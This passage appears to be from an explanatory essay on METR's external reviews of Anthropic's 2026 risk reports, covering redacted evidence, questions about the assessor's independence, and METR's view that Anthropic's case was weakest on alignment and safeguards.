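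METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of the February report, which argued that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In both cases, the argument was bad, but the reviewers believed its conclusion for other reasons.

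Giving an assessor better access to private data does not necessarily give the public better evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could increase the risk by showing other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, but a company with something to hide could also give it.

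Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and Mother Jones reports some doubts about its independence. METR depends on companies for access, and some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees. One co-author of the October assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, and its updated policy would now require someone in that position to withdraw.

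Agreement that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited also stops applying as capabilities grow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR found Anthropic's argument weakest on alignment and safeguards, and the company will need better evidence about both for a more capable model.
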